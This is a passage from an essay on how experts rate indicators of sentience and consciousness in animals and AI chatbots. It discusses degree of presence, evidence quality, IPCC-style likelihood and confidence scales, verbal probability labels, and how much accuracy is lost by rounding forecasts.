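A more ambitious remedy would be to treat an expert's answer as evidence about the indicator rather than a direct measure of it. Suppose a committed sceptic, asked whether a chatbot has preferences, has a 95% chance of saying "no" if it does and a 99% chance if it doesn't. The sceptic's "no" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. A "no" from someone who often says "yes" would count for much more.

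Shiller and colleagues decided against this because they had no principled way to choose such percentages, and with so few experts the chosen figures would largely determine the outcome. That is a fair reason, but the simple average also assumes that the sceptic's answer should count as much as everyone else's, however predictable it was.

### Ratings of 2024 models and the 2026 update

All the published ratings of chatbots are for "2024 LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots). Shiller and colleagues name GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples and exclude later reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strange choice, because Google released it in 2025 as a reasoning model.

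Like the crab column in the 2019 table, this column covers several different things under one name. For example, the models accept different kinds of input, so an expert rating Cross-Modal Learning (the ability to connect information from different senses or channels) might want to give each model its own credence.

Shiller and colleagues chose these models because they were widely used and well enough understood for experts to judge. They did not think them the best candidates for consciousness among AI systems. Some of the ratings, such as those for being carbon-based, will stay true of later models. But a 2024 rating for Planning Competence or performance on visual reasoning puzzles is little evidence about a model from 2026. In replies to readers of *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways*, a January 2026 summary, the team said it hoped to collect data on newer systems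 and use the data to make forecasts.

In a note added to the paper, Shiller and colleagues state that an August 2026 feature in *The Economist* uses the same model and indicators, with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. They don't give the number of new surveys or explain what the process calibrates. It could change the indicator ratings by correcting the experts' credences, perhaps after testing the experts on questions with known answers. It could instead leave the ratings as they are and adjust the model until it gives sensible results for humans.

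Until the new version is out, comparing the magazine's figures with those from January is risky. A higher probability for a newer chatbot could come from the chatbot itself, a different group of experts or the calibration. Separating these causes would require the new experts to rate the 2024 models too, or the earlier experts to rate the new models.

Arvo Muñoz Morán, a member of the team, also co-wrote a separate assessment, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). It sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description they treat as critical, from outward behaviour to the relation between an organism and its environment. It develops indicators for each level and rates current AI systems on them. Because the indicators are organised differently, these ratings can't simply replace the 2024 ones.

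## Degree of presence and quality of evidence

Some indicators, such as the use of neurotransmitters, are either present or absent, while others, such as a centralised nervous system, can be present to almost any extent. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many of the indicators in its 2019 table, perhaps most, come in degrees, and that its labels don't necessarily reflect this. It gives the example of a rater who might have a credence of 0.8 that animal A has a nervous system 40% as centralised as some standard, and a credence of 0.4 that animal B has one 80% as centralised.

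Which animal ranks higher depends on the scoring method. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rater assigns the remaining probability in each case to no centralisation at all.

| Way of scoring | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence alone | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Credence × degree | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Credence that centralisation is above 50% | 0 | 0.4 |

Lowering the threshold in the last row from 50% to 30% would put A ahead again, by 0.8 to 0.4. In the 2019 table, A would be a "likely yes" if the rater thought 40% was enough to count as centralised, and a "likely no" otherwise. The label would move from one end of the scale to the other with no change in what the rater believes about the animal.

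Multiplying credence by degree assumes that evidence for sentience grows in proportion to the degree, so that certainty of 40% counts the same as an even chance of 80% or none. The result also depends on which degrees get the remaining probability. For animal A, if that 0.2 went to 60% centralisation instead of no centralisation, the animal's expected degree would be 0.44, not 0.32.

Rethink Priorities kept a single axis for simplicity, and added a comment or an appendix where a label needed qualifying. There are good practical reasons for this, since the table was already large and raters would need a standard for measuring degree. An octopus is about a third centralised by neuron count, because most of its neurons are in its arms, but it might score much higher if the standard were how far the brain can direct the arms. Two raters could therefore agree on all the facts and still enter different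 degrees.

The drawback of putting qualifications in comments is that readers can't sort or count them. The team built the table for readers to sort, and anyone who adds up the positive labels loses the qualifications. Adding a second axis only for the indicators that come in degrees would have taken less work than adding one for every cell.

### What counts as enough

The Digital Consciousness Model also uses one number per indicator. Shiller and colleagues treat a graded property as present once a system has enough of it to count as evidence. This makes the meaning of a "yes" clearer than in the 2019 table, but the answer depends heavily on how much of the property they consider enough.

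Suppose an expert knows that one chatbot plans just well enough for the indicator to count as present, and that another falls just short. The indicator will be present in every run for the first chatbot, as it would be for one that plans flawlessly, and absent from every run for the second, as it would be for a program that can't plan at all. The two chatbots get opposite ratings even though they plan almost equally well.

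Shiller and colleagues admit that this loses information. They argue that the model reconstructs the continuous nature of these properties by drawing each indicator many times from the experts' fractional credences. That works only if experts use the credence to express degree. If an expert answers 0.5 because a chatbot plans half as well as a person, the model treats the chatbot as a full planner in half the runs and a non-planner in the other half, and the average may be roughly right. An expert who follows the definition and is sure the chatbot plans well enough answers 1, so the model can't recover how well it plans.

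The bar for counting a feature as present also affects how strongly its presence supports consciousness. The model has a setting called demandingness, which is how rarely non-conscious systems have a feature. Shiller and colleagues also suggest thinking of it as the degree to which the feature needs to be present. For a feature that strongly supports consciousness, finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 6.7 if the feature is strongly demanding, but by only 1.1 if it is strongly undemanding. Failing to find it multiplies the odds by 0.3 in the demanding case and 0.14 in the undemanding one, so lacking an undemanding feature is stronger evidence against consciousness.

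Shiller and colleagues say they tried to be neither too strict nor too liberal, and that this may make the result for chickens seem implausibly low to some readers. A reader who thinks a small amount of intelligence is enough could not correct for this by changing the experts' credences, because those credences already depend on how much the experts thought was enough.

The same ambiguity affects the final result. Some philosophers think that consciousness is vague or comes in degrees. Shiller and colleagues suggest that readers who hold this view may be able to treat the model's output as an expected amount of consciousness. A result of 0.3 for a chicken, for example, could then mean that it is certainly conscious to a small degree or that it has a 30% chance of being fully conscious.

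A future version may give indicators and features several levels, such as absent, low, medium and high, but it would be difficult to specify how strongly each level counts. Suppose each of the 206 indicators is evidence for one feature that is either present or absent. A yes-or-no indicator then needs two probabilities, one for each state of the feature, which makes 412 in all. With four levels, each indicator needs six, or 1,236 in all. If the features also have four levels, the total is 2,472, and few of those probabilities would be based on any data.

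### Two ways to arrive at 0.5

Adding a degree of presence would still leave out how much evidence supports the rating. Two raters could each have a credence of 0.5 that the next crayfish to take some new test will pass it, even though one has seen no results and the other has seen 98, of which 49 were passes.

Statisticians often describe beliefs like these with a beta distribution, which spreads probability over every possible pass rate from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which work roughly like counts of passes and failures, and the credence that the next crayfish will pass is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The rater with no results can start with *a* = *b* = 1, which makes every pass rate equally likely. For the other rater, 49 passes and 49 failures bring both parameters to 50. A single new pass then adds 1 to *a*:

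- No earlier results: 2 / 3, or about 0.67
- 98 earlier results: 51 / 101, or about 0.505

Two raters can both give an indicator a credence of 0.5, yet the same new result may change one rater's credence a lot and the other's hardly at all. Evidence quality in this sense is how strongly a credence resists change, and the number 0.5 alone doesn't show it.

The arithmetic works because the unknown quantity is a rate, so it doesn't carry over directly to a yes-or-no question, such as whether crayfish have a particular kind of receptor. If two raters both have a credence of 0.5 and see a result with a likelihood ratio of 3, both should move to 0.75, however much either had read before.

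Earlier evidence still matters in such cases because it affects what the likelihood ratio should be. A rater who has seen a test for the receptor give contradictory results for years has reason to think it is unreliable and should treat the next positive result as having a ratio close to 1. A rater who doesn't know this history might take the result at face value. A note on the quality of the evidence therefore helps the next rater judge how much a new finding should count.

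The quality of evidence also depends on more than the number of results. The beta calculation treats each result as independent, so it would make a rater's credence just as hard to change if all 98 results came from one laboratory with the same faulty equipment. In that case, a single good experiment elsewhere ought to change the rater's mind. Most of the work on anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish comes from one group, so a credence based on it should be easier to change than the number of papers suggests.

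Shiller and colleagues ran into this issue when they tested different priors for consciousness. Two of the priors had an average of 0.5, but the Moderate prior was more confident than the Uniform prior and so harder to change. For most theories, the choice of prior did not affect whether the probability of consciousness rose or fell. But on one version of recurrent processing theory, which associates consciousness with repeated processing loops, the same evidence about chatbots raised the probability from the Uniform prior and lowered it from the Moderate one. They suspect that uncertainty within that theory had a larger effect when the prior was weaker.

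The experts' ratings of indicators don't show the amount or quality of the evidence behind them. An expert who answers 0.5 after reading twenty conflicting papers gives the same rating as one who guesses 0.5. The 2019 table is a little more informative because it has separate entries for missing or indirect evidence and links to the studies. Still, readers have to follow the links to tell whether a "lean yes" rests on one study or twenty.

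### The IPCC's two scales

Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors separate scales for how probable a finding is and how good the evidence for it is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules.

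The likelihood scale has seven terms with fixed ranges. "Likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "about as likely as not" 33–66%. Unlike those of the 2019 labels, the ranges overlap, so a finding with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely, and authors may choose the narrower term when they can support it.

The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no numbers. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both ratings, but Mastrandrea and colleagues give authors some flexibility in combining them. They also warn against reading confidence as a probability.

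Authors usually rate a finding on only one of the two scales. They should state a probability for an event only if their confidence is high or very high, and then they don't have to mention the confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should use neither scale and describe the evidence and agreement in those words.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also rule out using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The Welfare Range Table did something close to this by defining "unknown" as a credence of exactly 50%. Under the IPCC's rule, a rater who had found no research on an indicator in shrimps would write only "limited evidence". That describes the state of research more honestly, but a model that requires a number couldn't use it.

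The IPCC system can also handle degree without a third scale, because authors can attach a likelihood to a range of values. For example, they might say that a change in temperature is likely to fall between two figures. The figures give the degree, "likely" gives the probability, and the confidence level reflects the quality of the evidence. An equivalent statement for crayfish would be that strong shocks are very likely to cut the time the animals spend in the light by at least half, with medium confidence because one group did most of the research. However, a confidence level alone would be preferable here under the IPCC's rules, since medium confidence is too low for a probability.

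Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend matching the form of a statement to how much is known. If only the direction of an effect is known, authors give a confidence level where possible. If the evidence supports a range, they add a probability for it. If there is enough information, they should give a full probability distribution. This would suit the indicators well, because research supports a measured range for some of them and barely supports a direction for others. A 2021 report on sentience in decapods and cephalopods adopted part of this approach by attaching confidence levels to its criteria.

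People given two scales may not keep them apart. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed authors working on IPCC reports. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 53% of social scientists, 52% of life scientists and 50% of engineers. These figures probably overstate how often the guidance was followed, because respondents were reporting their own habits.

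The authors used the confidence scale broadly as intended. When Kause and colleagues gave them combinations of evidence and agreement, they assigned higher confidence as either increased, though evidence had more effect than agreement. With robust evidence, 3% declined to give a confidence level when agreement was high and 14% declined when it was low. Most therefore still gave a single confidence level when the two ratings conflicted.

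They had more trouble keeping confidence separate from likelihood. When asked what range of probabilities a term such as "likely" covers, they gave a wider range for findings with medium confidence than for findings with high confidence. Kause and colleagues also describe earlier interviews in which some IPCC authors treated the two scales as interchangeable, while others took confidence as a judgement about how good the likelihood estimate was.

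If climate scientists with written guidance mix up the two, raters of sentience indicators probably would too. The mixing is partly reasonable, because a wider range is a sensible way to express weak evidence about a quantity. Someone who widens the range has understood the confidence rating, even though they have broken the rule. The greater danger is counting the same doubt twice, by lowering the credence and also giving the evidence a low quality rating.

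### Partly met indicators in AI systems

The best-known list of indicators for AI uses neither scale. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, meaning subjective experience of any kind. They took as a working assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Their summary describes some indicators as "clearly met" by existing AI systems and others as "arguably" met.

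Many standard networks clearly meet the indicator for algorithmic recurrence because they repeatedly apply the same operation to their own earlier results. Agency is harder to judge. It requires a system to learn from feedback and choose outputs that pursue goals, "especially where this involves flexible responsiveness to competing goals". Butlin and colleagues say that current systems arguably meet the first part.

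The word "especially" in Butlin and colleagues' agency indicator means that a system can meet it to two degrees. A program that learns to win a game meets the basic version. An animal that trades food against safety, and changes its priorities as it gets hungry, meets the stronger version, which Butlin and colleagues find more compelling as evidence. If the only rating were "yes", the program and the animal would be rated the same.

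Here, the word "arguably" expresses doubt about how much agency requires, not poor evidence about the systems. Engineers already know how a game-playing program learns, and another experiment on it wouldn't settle what agency requires. A low score for evidence quality would therefore misdirect researchers toward studying the program further.

Butlin and colleagues split some other graded properties into steps. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a central workspace with limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised modules. Their list has four indicators for this theory: specialised modules that can work in parallel, a limited workspace, broadcast to all the modules, and attention that lets the workspace query modules one after another. Each indicator builds on the earlier ones, so a system can meet some without meeting all, and a reader can see which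 ones it meets.

Even a single step can be only partly met. Goyal and colleagues (2022) built a network whose modules compete to write to a shared space, which then broadcasts to all of them. But each module handled one item in a sequence or one part of an image, and all the modules contributed in similar ways to the same task. Butlin and colleagues therefore question whether the modules were specialised. This description is more informative than a credence of 0.5 because it identifies what is missing, but it cannot be used in a calculation.

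In other cases the uncertainty comes from missing evidence. Butlin and colleagues count a system as embodied if it has learned how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this knowledge in perception or control. Researchers might know how they trained a network and that it controls a virtual body successfully, but not whether it uses such knowledge to do so. Settling this would take interpretability work, which examines what a network encodes internally, because more observations of the body moving well would add little.

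Butlin and colleagues defend some vagueness in the indicators. They argue that indicators precise enough to need no interpretation would go well beyond the theories and have less evidence behind them. This is a reason to be wary of exact cut-offs. If a theory requires a limited workspace for consciousness but doesn't specify the limit, a rule that sets it at some number of dimensions would make the ratings more consistent without making them better evidence.

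They propose basing the probability that a system is conscious on how similar its functions are to those in the theories, how good the evidence for the theories is, and how likely it is that computation is enough for consciousness. The first factor, similarity, covers degree of presence. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and others, 2025) continues this approach. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (Koch, 2026) summarises it as one in which each indicator changes the probability that a system is conscious, and the combined profile informs the overall assessment.

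Koch warns that an artificial system may have only an "operational analogue" of a brain function, one that matches it at too abstract a level to preserve whatever made the function evidence of consciousness. A system that looked 80% similar might then lack that property entirely. A degree of similarity is useful only if the scale measures the right property, and Koch argues that evidence from animals and humans can't establish that it does for machines.

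### Spreading probability over degrees

The general solution is to replace the single credence with a probability for each degree. The rater of animal A would put 0.8 on 40% centralisation and 0.2 on none, and the rater of animal B would put 0.4 on 80% and 0.6 on none. The Welfare Footprint method, which estimates how much pain animals experience, similarly spreads probability over grades of pain intensity. Readers can calculate every score in the table of the two animals from these distributions, but they cannot recover either distribution from 0.32 alone.

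The distributions also separate the rater's job from the question of how strongly each degree of centralisation counts for or against sentience. If the prior is again one in six, and the likelihood ratios are 0.5 for no centralisation, 2 for 40% and 10 for 80%, the probabilities of sentience would be about 0.09, 0.29 and 0.67. Weighting these by the rater's credences gives 0.25 for animal A and 0.32 for animal B.

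If moderate centralisation is instead nearly as good a sign as strong centralisation, with a ratio of 8 at 40%, animal A rises to 0.51 and B stays at 0.32. The order reverses, although the raters' judgements about the nervous systems are the same. With a single axis, each rater would have to guess which of these views was right before deciding whether 40% deserved a "yes".

A distribution over degrees still doesn't capture the quality of the evidence. A rater who knows nothing about the spatial memory of spiders might spread probability evenly over four grades. A rater who has read a great deal, knows that species differ widely, and has to rate a spider chosen at random might do the same. A new study of one species should change the first rater's distribution much more than the second's. Raters would need to add a short note on the evidence, in the IPCC's terms or as a rough number of independent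 studies.

Giving a probability for each grade takes considerable work. With four grades, a rater has to give three probabilities for each indicator, since the fourth follows from the others. For the 206 indicators in the Digital Consciousness Model, that means 618 numbers for each system. The existing survey asked for one number per indicator, and most of the experts on chatbots answered only part of it. A longer survey would probably get fewer complete answers, or more careless ones.

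The grades also need definitions. The welfare range reviewers had only one boundary to apply, between "no" and "yes", and they applied it unevenly to pigs and honey bees. Four grades have three boundaries, and without a clear description of each grade, the extra numbers might mostly reflect how strict the raters are.

A simpler version would use credences that a system has the indicator to at least a low, a medium and a high degree. The existing model draws separately for each credence, so with credences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, about 15% of the draws would be impossible, such as a system with a high degree of planning that lacks a medium degree. The model would instead have to draw the grade once for each system.

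Most indicators don't need grades. One number is enough for whether a system uses neurotransmitters, and for any indicator too weak to affect the verdict. Grades are most useful for the few indicators that come in degrees, are strong evidence and have been studied well enough to distinguish one grade from another.

### Uses that need the extra axes

The 2019 labels are enough for someone who only wants to find out which invertebrates have passed a test of tool use. Choosing what to research also depends on the quality of the evidence. If two indicators both have a credence of 0.5, we will usually learn more from a new experiment on the one that nobody has studied. A funder would also want to know how much weight the indicator carries and whether an experiment could settle the doubt. Interpretability work could settle the doubt about the network with the virtual body, but not the question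 of how much agency is enough.

Rules about how to treat animals or AI systems depend on the degree to which an indicator is present. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) extends the work of Butlin and colleagues from what the evidence shows to what people should do about it. It groups their indicators, along with others, into five dimensions relevant to welfare and links these to specific duties through thresholds and gradations. Applying a duty that begins at a threshold requires the probability that a system is above it, while applying one that grows by stages requires the probability of each stage. A credence that the indicator is "present" provides either probability only if the rater happened to use the same cut-off as the rule.

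Thresholds also make unlikely high grades important. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask climate authors to report the extremes of a distribution where they can, because an improbable outcome may have severe consequences. If a rater thinks an animal probably has a mild form of an indicator of suffering but gives a 5% chance to a severe form, an average would hide the possibility that matters most for deciding how to treat the animal.

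Tracking AI systems over time requires rating both the degree of presence and the quality of evidence. Suppose the experts' average credence that chatbots plan well enough to count rises from 0.6 in one survey to 0.95 in the next. The newer chatbots may plan better, or better studies may have shown what the older ones could already do. Once the credence is near 1, it can barely rise further as planning improves, even if a much higher degree of planning would be stronger evidence of consciousness. If the experts had recorded the degree of planning and the state of the evidence each time, later readers could tell whether the planning or the studies had improved.

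## False precision and false vagueness

A rater must decide how finely to mark each axis of a rating. False precision means stating a judgement more finely than the grounds for it allow, as when a rater writes 0.83 but could give no reason for preferring it to 0.75. False vagueness is the opposite mistake. If a rater with excellent evidence for a credence of 0.99 writes only "likely yes", readers can't tell whether the credence is 0.99 or 0.76. The four people who built the 2019 invertebrate table disagreed about which mistake was worse.

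### The opinion piece of 2019

The table's four authors were evenly split on whether it was a good idea to publish the probability that each kind of animal was sentient. They settled on an unofficial opinion piece in which Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues (2019) each gave a personal view.

Jason Schukraft argued against publishing numbers so early. Numbers are easy to put into a calculation, but "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets". People would repeat that Rethink Priorities gives ants an X% chance of feeling pleasure and pain, and forget the caveats. He also doubted that the numbers would be very useful. A campaign is more likely to target insects in general than one species of fruit fly, and a charity can't use a probability of sentience alone to compare a day of an insect's life with a day of a bird's. Biologists, whose help the project needed, might take such estimates as a sign of poor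 research. And nobody can check whether estimates of sentience are well calibrated. Schukraft still wanted researchers to write down their own estimates regularly to see how their views changed.

Daniela Waldhorn also declined to give numbers, but sorted the taxa into ordered categories, from "very probably yes" to "very probably no", with written criteria for each. Waldhorn warned that the steps between categories may not be equal. The scale therefore supports the claim that honey bees are more likely to be conscious than jellyfish, but not any claim about how much more likely.

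Marcus Davis gave ranges, such as 30–90% for octopuses, 5–60% for crayfish and 2–50% for honey bees. Davis did not expect the estimates to be well calibrated and thought the ranking was more useful than the figures. Davis also called it "probably foolhardy" to put the single best guesses into a cost-effectiveness analysis. For little-studied animals, Davis said any number was largely a forecast of what future studies would find.

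Peter Hurford shared these doubts about calibration but gave single numbers anyway, because they expressed his views more clearly than words would and could make disagreements more precise. He had not written down any probabilities before the project, so he reconstructed them afterwards. By that reconstruction, his probability for fruit flies had risen from 10% to 30%.

Here are the three sets of answers for four of the taxa. Hurford's figures are for phenomenal consciousness, which is sentience in Rethink Priorities' broad sense.

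| Taxon | Waldhorn | Davis | Hurford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | Probably yes | 5–50% | 30% |
| Sea hares | Possibly no | About 0.001–5% | 5% |
| Moon jellyfish | Probably no | Below 1% | Below 3% |
| *C. elegans* | Probably no | Below 1% | Below 2% |

"Probably yes" for fruit flies suggests a probability above one half, the top of Davis's range. But Waldhorn defined the category by kinds of evidence, not odds, so the two may disagree less than they seem to. The rating for sea hares is even harder to interpret. Waldhorn put them under "possibly no" while writing that there is more evidence for their sentience than against it. A reader could reasonably take this to mean 5%, Hurford's figure, or 40%, eight times that. Hurford's argument for numbers is strongest here, because we can't tell from the words alone whether Waldhorn and Hurford disagree.

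### Which objections apply to single indicators

All four were discussing the overall probability that an animal is sentient. Each cell of a sentience table instead contains a rating for a single indicator, and some of the objections are weaker there.

Calibration is the clearest case, since later experiments can test a rating of an observable indicator. Suppose that in 2014, when only the crayfish study existed, two raters had estimated the probability that another laboratory would find anxiety-like behaviour in a different crustacean. One said 0.9 and the other 0.6. Three years later, researchers found it in a small freshwater species. The Brier score, a common penalty for such estimates, is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so the first rater would get 0.01 and the second 0.16. One result proves little, but fifty would start to show whose estimates are more reliable.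 Davis's remark that an estimate is a forecast about future studies is a reason for caution about ratings of sentience, but it also explains why ratings of observable indicators can be tested.

Such scoring can mislead because journals seldom publish negative results, so a rater who wrote 0.95 in every cell might look well calibrated for years. A fairer test would use experiments that researchers had registered in advance and promised to report whatever the results. It would also need questions with clear answers. Schukraft's point about calibration applies in full to vague or theory-laden indicators, such as Emotional Understanding in chatbots.

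The worry about lost caveats applies differently to single indicators. Hardly anyone will quote one cell out of 954 in a headline, but a model that combines hundreds of credences drops all their caveats at once. Verbal labels don't prevent this. Rethink Priorities published no scores, but its write-up counted the positive labels and reported that crayfish have 54% of the indicators, a figure that carries no more caveats than a probability would. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that few people have rigorously tested the common objection that precise probabilities mislead those who use them.

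Schukraft complains that we can infer little about a larger group from a probability for one species. The same is true when rating indicators, but this doesn't favor words over numbers, because "likely yes" has the same limitation. Raters don't need to know how much an insect's life matters compared with a bird's, because nobody allocates money based on one indicator's rating. Probabilities can also be scientifically respectable, since climate scientists publish them in IPCC reports under written rules. Biologists are probably suspicious of them because there is no clear method for producing them, but a rating of one indicator can at least include links to the experiments behind it.

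### What people understand by a probability word

The case against verbal labels starts with a March 1951 report in which US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the report, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds.

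In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls then asking the other board members what probability they had meant by the wording they had approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had worked on the sentence together and believed that they agreed.

Kent and a colleague tried to fix meanings for the words. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, then realised that the evidence did not justify such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. Their final chart had five steps: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin of between 5 and 12 points. They used "possible" on its own only for things to which nobody could assign odds. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought that this gave language a "bogus precision", the same complaint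 that people now make about numbers.

Kent also knew the danger that Schukraft describes. The agencies once had to produce tables of figures that were mostly guesswork, so they printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text.

In 1986 Wallsten and colleagues introduced membership functions to measure the vagueness of probability words. They asked people how well a word such as "likely" describes each of many probabilities, and plotted the answers from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A person might give 70% a score of 1 for "likely", 55% a score of 0.4 and 20% a score of 0. The resulting curve is a hump that overlaps with the humps for neighbouring words, and "likely" has no sharp starting point. Rethink Priorities has "likely yes" begin at exactly 75%, which gives the phrase a new meaning that readers have to learn.

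Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers in Illinois 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values it could have been meant to convey. One group saw only the verbal labels. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numeric range beside each label, either the official range or a narrower one.

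The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers took it to mean less than 70%. The share of best estimates outside the official definitions fell from 53% to 41% when the text included the numeric ranges. The median reading of "very unlikely", officially less than 10%, fell from 33% to 17%. The share of volunteers who put the terms in the wrong order at least once, for example by giving "very unlikely" a higher probability than "unlikely", fell from 64% to 50%.

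This was a small study at one American university, but the pattern holds much more widely. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numeric ranges beside the words brought people's readings closer to the definitions and made the terms easier to tell apart.

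Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested where to put the numeric ranges that define probability words. They showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and compared each person's lowest-to-highest range with the official one. On average the two overlapped by 32% when people saw words alone, 39% when they could click through to a table of definitions, and 66% when the range was in brackets after the word. Fewer than half of those with a link to the table clicked it. The share of best estimates inside the official range rose from 59% with words alone to 82% with brackets. A sentience table would therefore do better to include the range in every cell, as in "lean no (25–50%)", than to define its labels once in a key.

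The need is greater because organisations don't agree with one another. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) sets several of their scales side by side. Together with the US intelligence definitions that Wintle and colleagues used, they give "likely" these meanings:

| Organisation | Range for "likely" |
|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities ("likely yes") | 75–100% |
| IPCC | 66–100% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% |
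| NATO | 60–90% |
| US intelligence agencies | 55–80% |

Most of what "likely" means in intelligence reports falls under "lean yes" in the invertebrate table.

These experiments tested readers, whereas the raters of a sentience table choose the labels themselves with the definitions in front of them, but raters' own habits probably still matter. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), several literature reviews suggest that each person uses a word consistently but that people differ a great deal from one another, although other studies dispute the consistency. The order of the labels may therefore be meaningful if one person fills in a whole column, but if six people share the work, one rater's "lean yes" may match another's "likely yes".

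Adding a numeric range in brackets to a verbal label doesn't help if the event being rated is vague. Budescu and colleagues found that people gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of no more than four metres. They suspected that this was partly because the hot nights were loosely described, and advised authors to state probabilities mainly for events that they can define exactly. A credence of 0.7 that a chatbot shows "meaningful variation" in its responses is still vague, like "serious possibility", but because of the event rather than the probability.

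### How much accuracy rounding costs

Clear communication would be no gain if the extra digits meant nothing. The best test of whether they do comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The median losses were:

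| Number of bins | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Top 2% ("superforecasters") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |

The invertebrate table's scale has four bins. Friedman and colleagues did not test four, but the accuracy lost by rounding to four bins presumably lies between the losses for three and seven. That loss is small for an ordinary forecaster but proportionally large for the best ones, because their scores were already so good. If a forecaster says 0.99 about something that happens, the penalty is 0.0001. Rounding that forecast to 0.875, the midpoint of "likely yes", raises the penalty to about 0.016.

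Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use before finer distinctions stopped improving accuracy. Superforecasters could use about 11. The figures imply about three for an otherwise average forecaster who worked alone without training. An hour of probability training was associated with about two-thirds of a bin more, and working in a team with slightly less than half a bin more. By these estimates, four labels are about right for a typical rater but far too few for an excellent one. The estimates are deliberately cautious, though, because the method counts a finer scale as useful only when the improvement is statistically clear.

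Rounding sometimes improves forecasts. When Friedman and colleagues used a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, ordinary forecasters' estimates below about 0.14 or above about 0.86 improved when rounded to the middle of those bins, because those forecasters had been overconfident. Rounding made the superforecasters' extreme estimates worse. False precision is therefore a real fault in some people's numbers, concentrated near 0 and 1. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, accepted in an email published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but said that in geopolitical forecasting, using too few categories loses information, especially from the best forecasters.

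It is doubtful how far this extends to sentience. Every question in the tournament had an answer that judges could record, on average 76 days after the forecast. Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't describe forecasts over several years, and that they didn't test judgements about the present. They suspect that such judgements are easier than predictions, which would be encouraging for questions about a crab's nervous system. The volunteers also gave only numbers, so the study compares those numbers with rounded versions of them, not with words the volunteers chose.

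The organisers identified superforecasters by their scores at the end of each year. A panel of experts on chatbots may well include someone who can reliably distinguish 0.7 from 0.8, and whose precision is therefore worth keeping, but nobody can tell who that is until events settle some of the questions. This is a good reason to include checkable questions in any survey of indicators, such as whether a chatbot will complete a certain maze, even if they matter little for sentience. Good scores on those questions would be only indirect evidence about the same expert's answers on whether a chatbot has preferences, since skill in predicting behaviour may not carry over to disputes about concepts.

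### Ten ratings of "likely yes"

A credence bucket can matter far more in a calculation than in a single cell. Suppose a theory holds that an animal is conscious only if it has all of ten indicators, and that the indicators are independent of one another. An animal with a "likely yes" for each could have very different chances of meeting the theory's requirements, depending on where in the bucket the credences lie:

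- 0.99 each: 0.99^10, or about 0.90
- 0.875 each, the midpoint: 0.875^10, or about 0.26
- 0.76 each: 0.76^10, or about 0.06

The same ten labels can describe both an animal that almost certainly qualifies and one that almost certainly doesn't. Kent noticed the effect in ordinary prose. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean about 75%, then "we believe it likely" should mean about 56%, though no author who writes it intends that.

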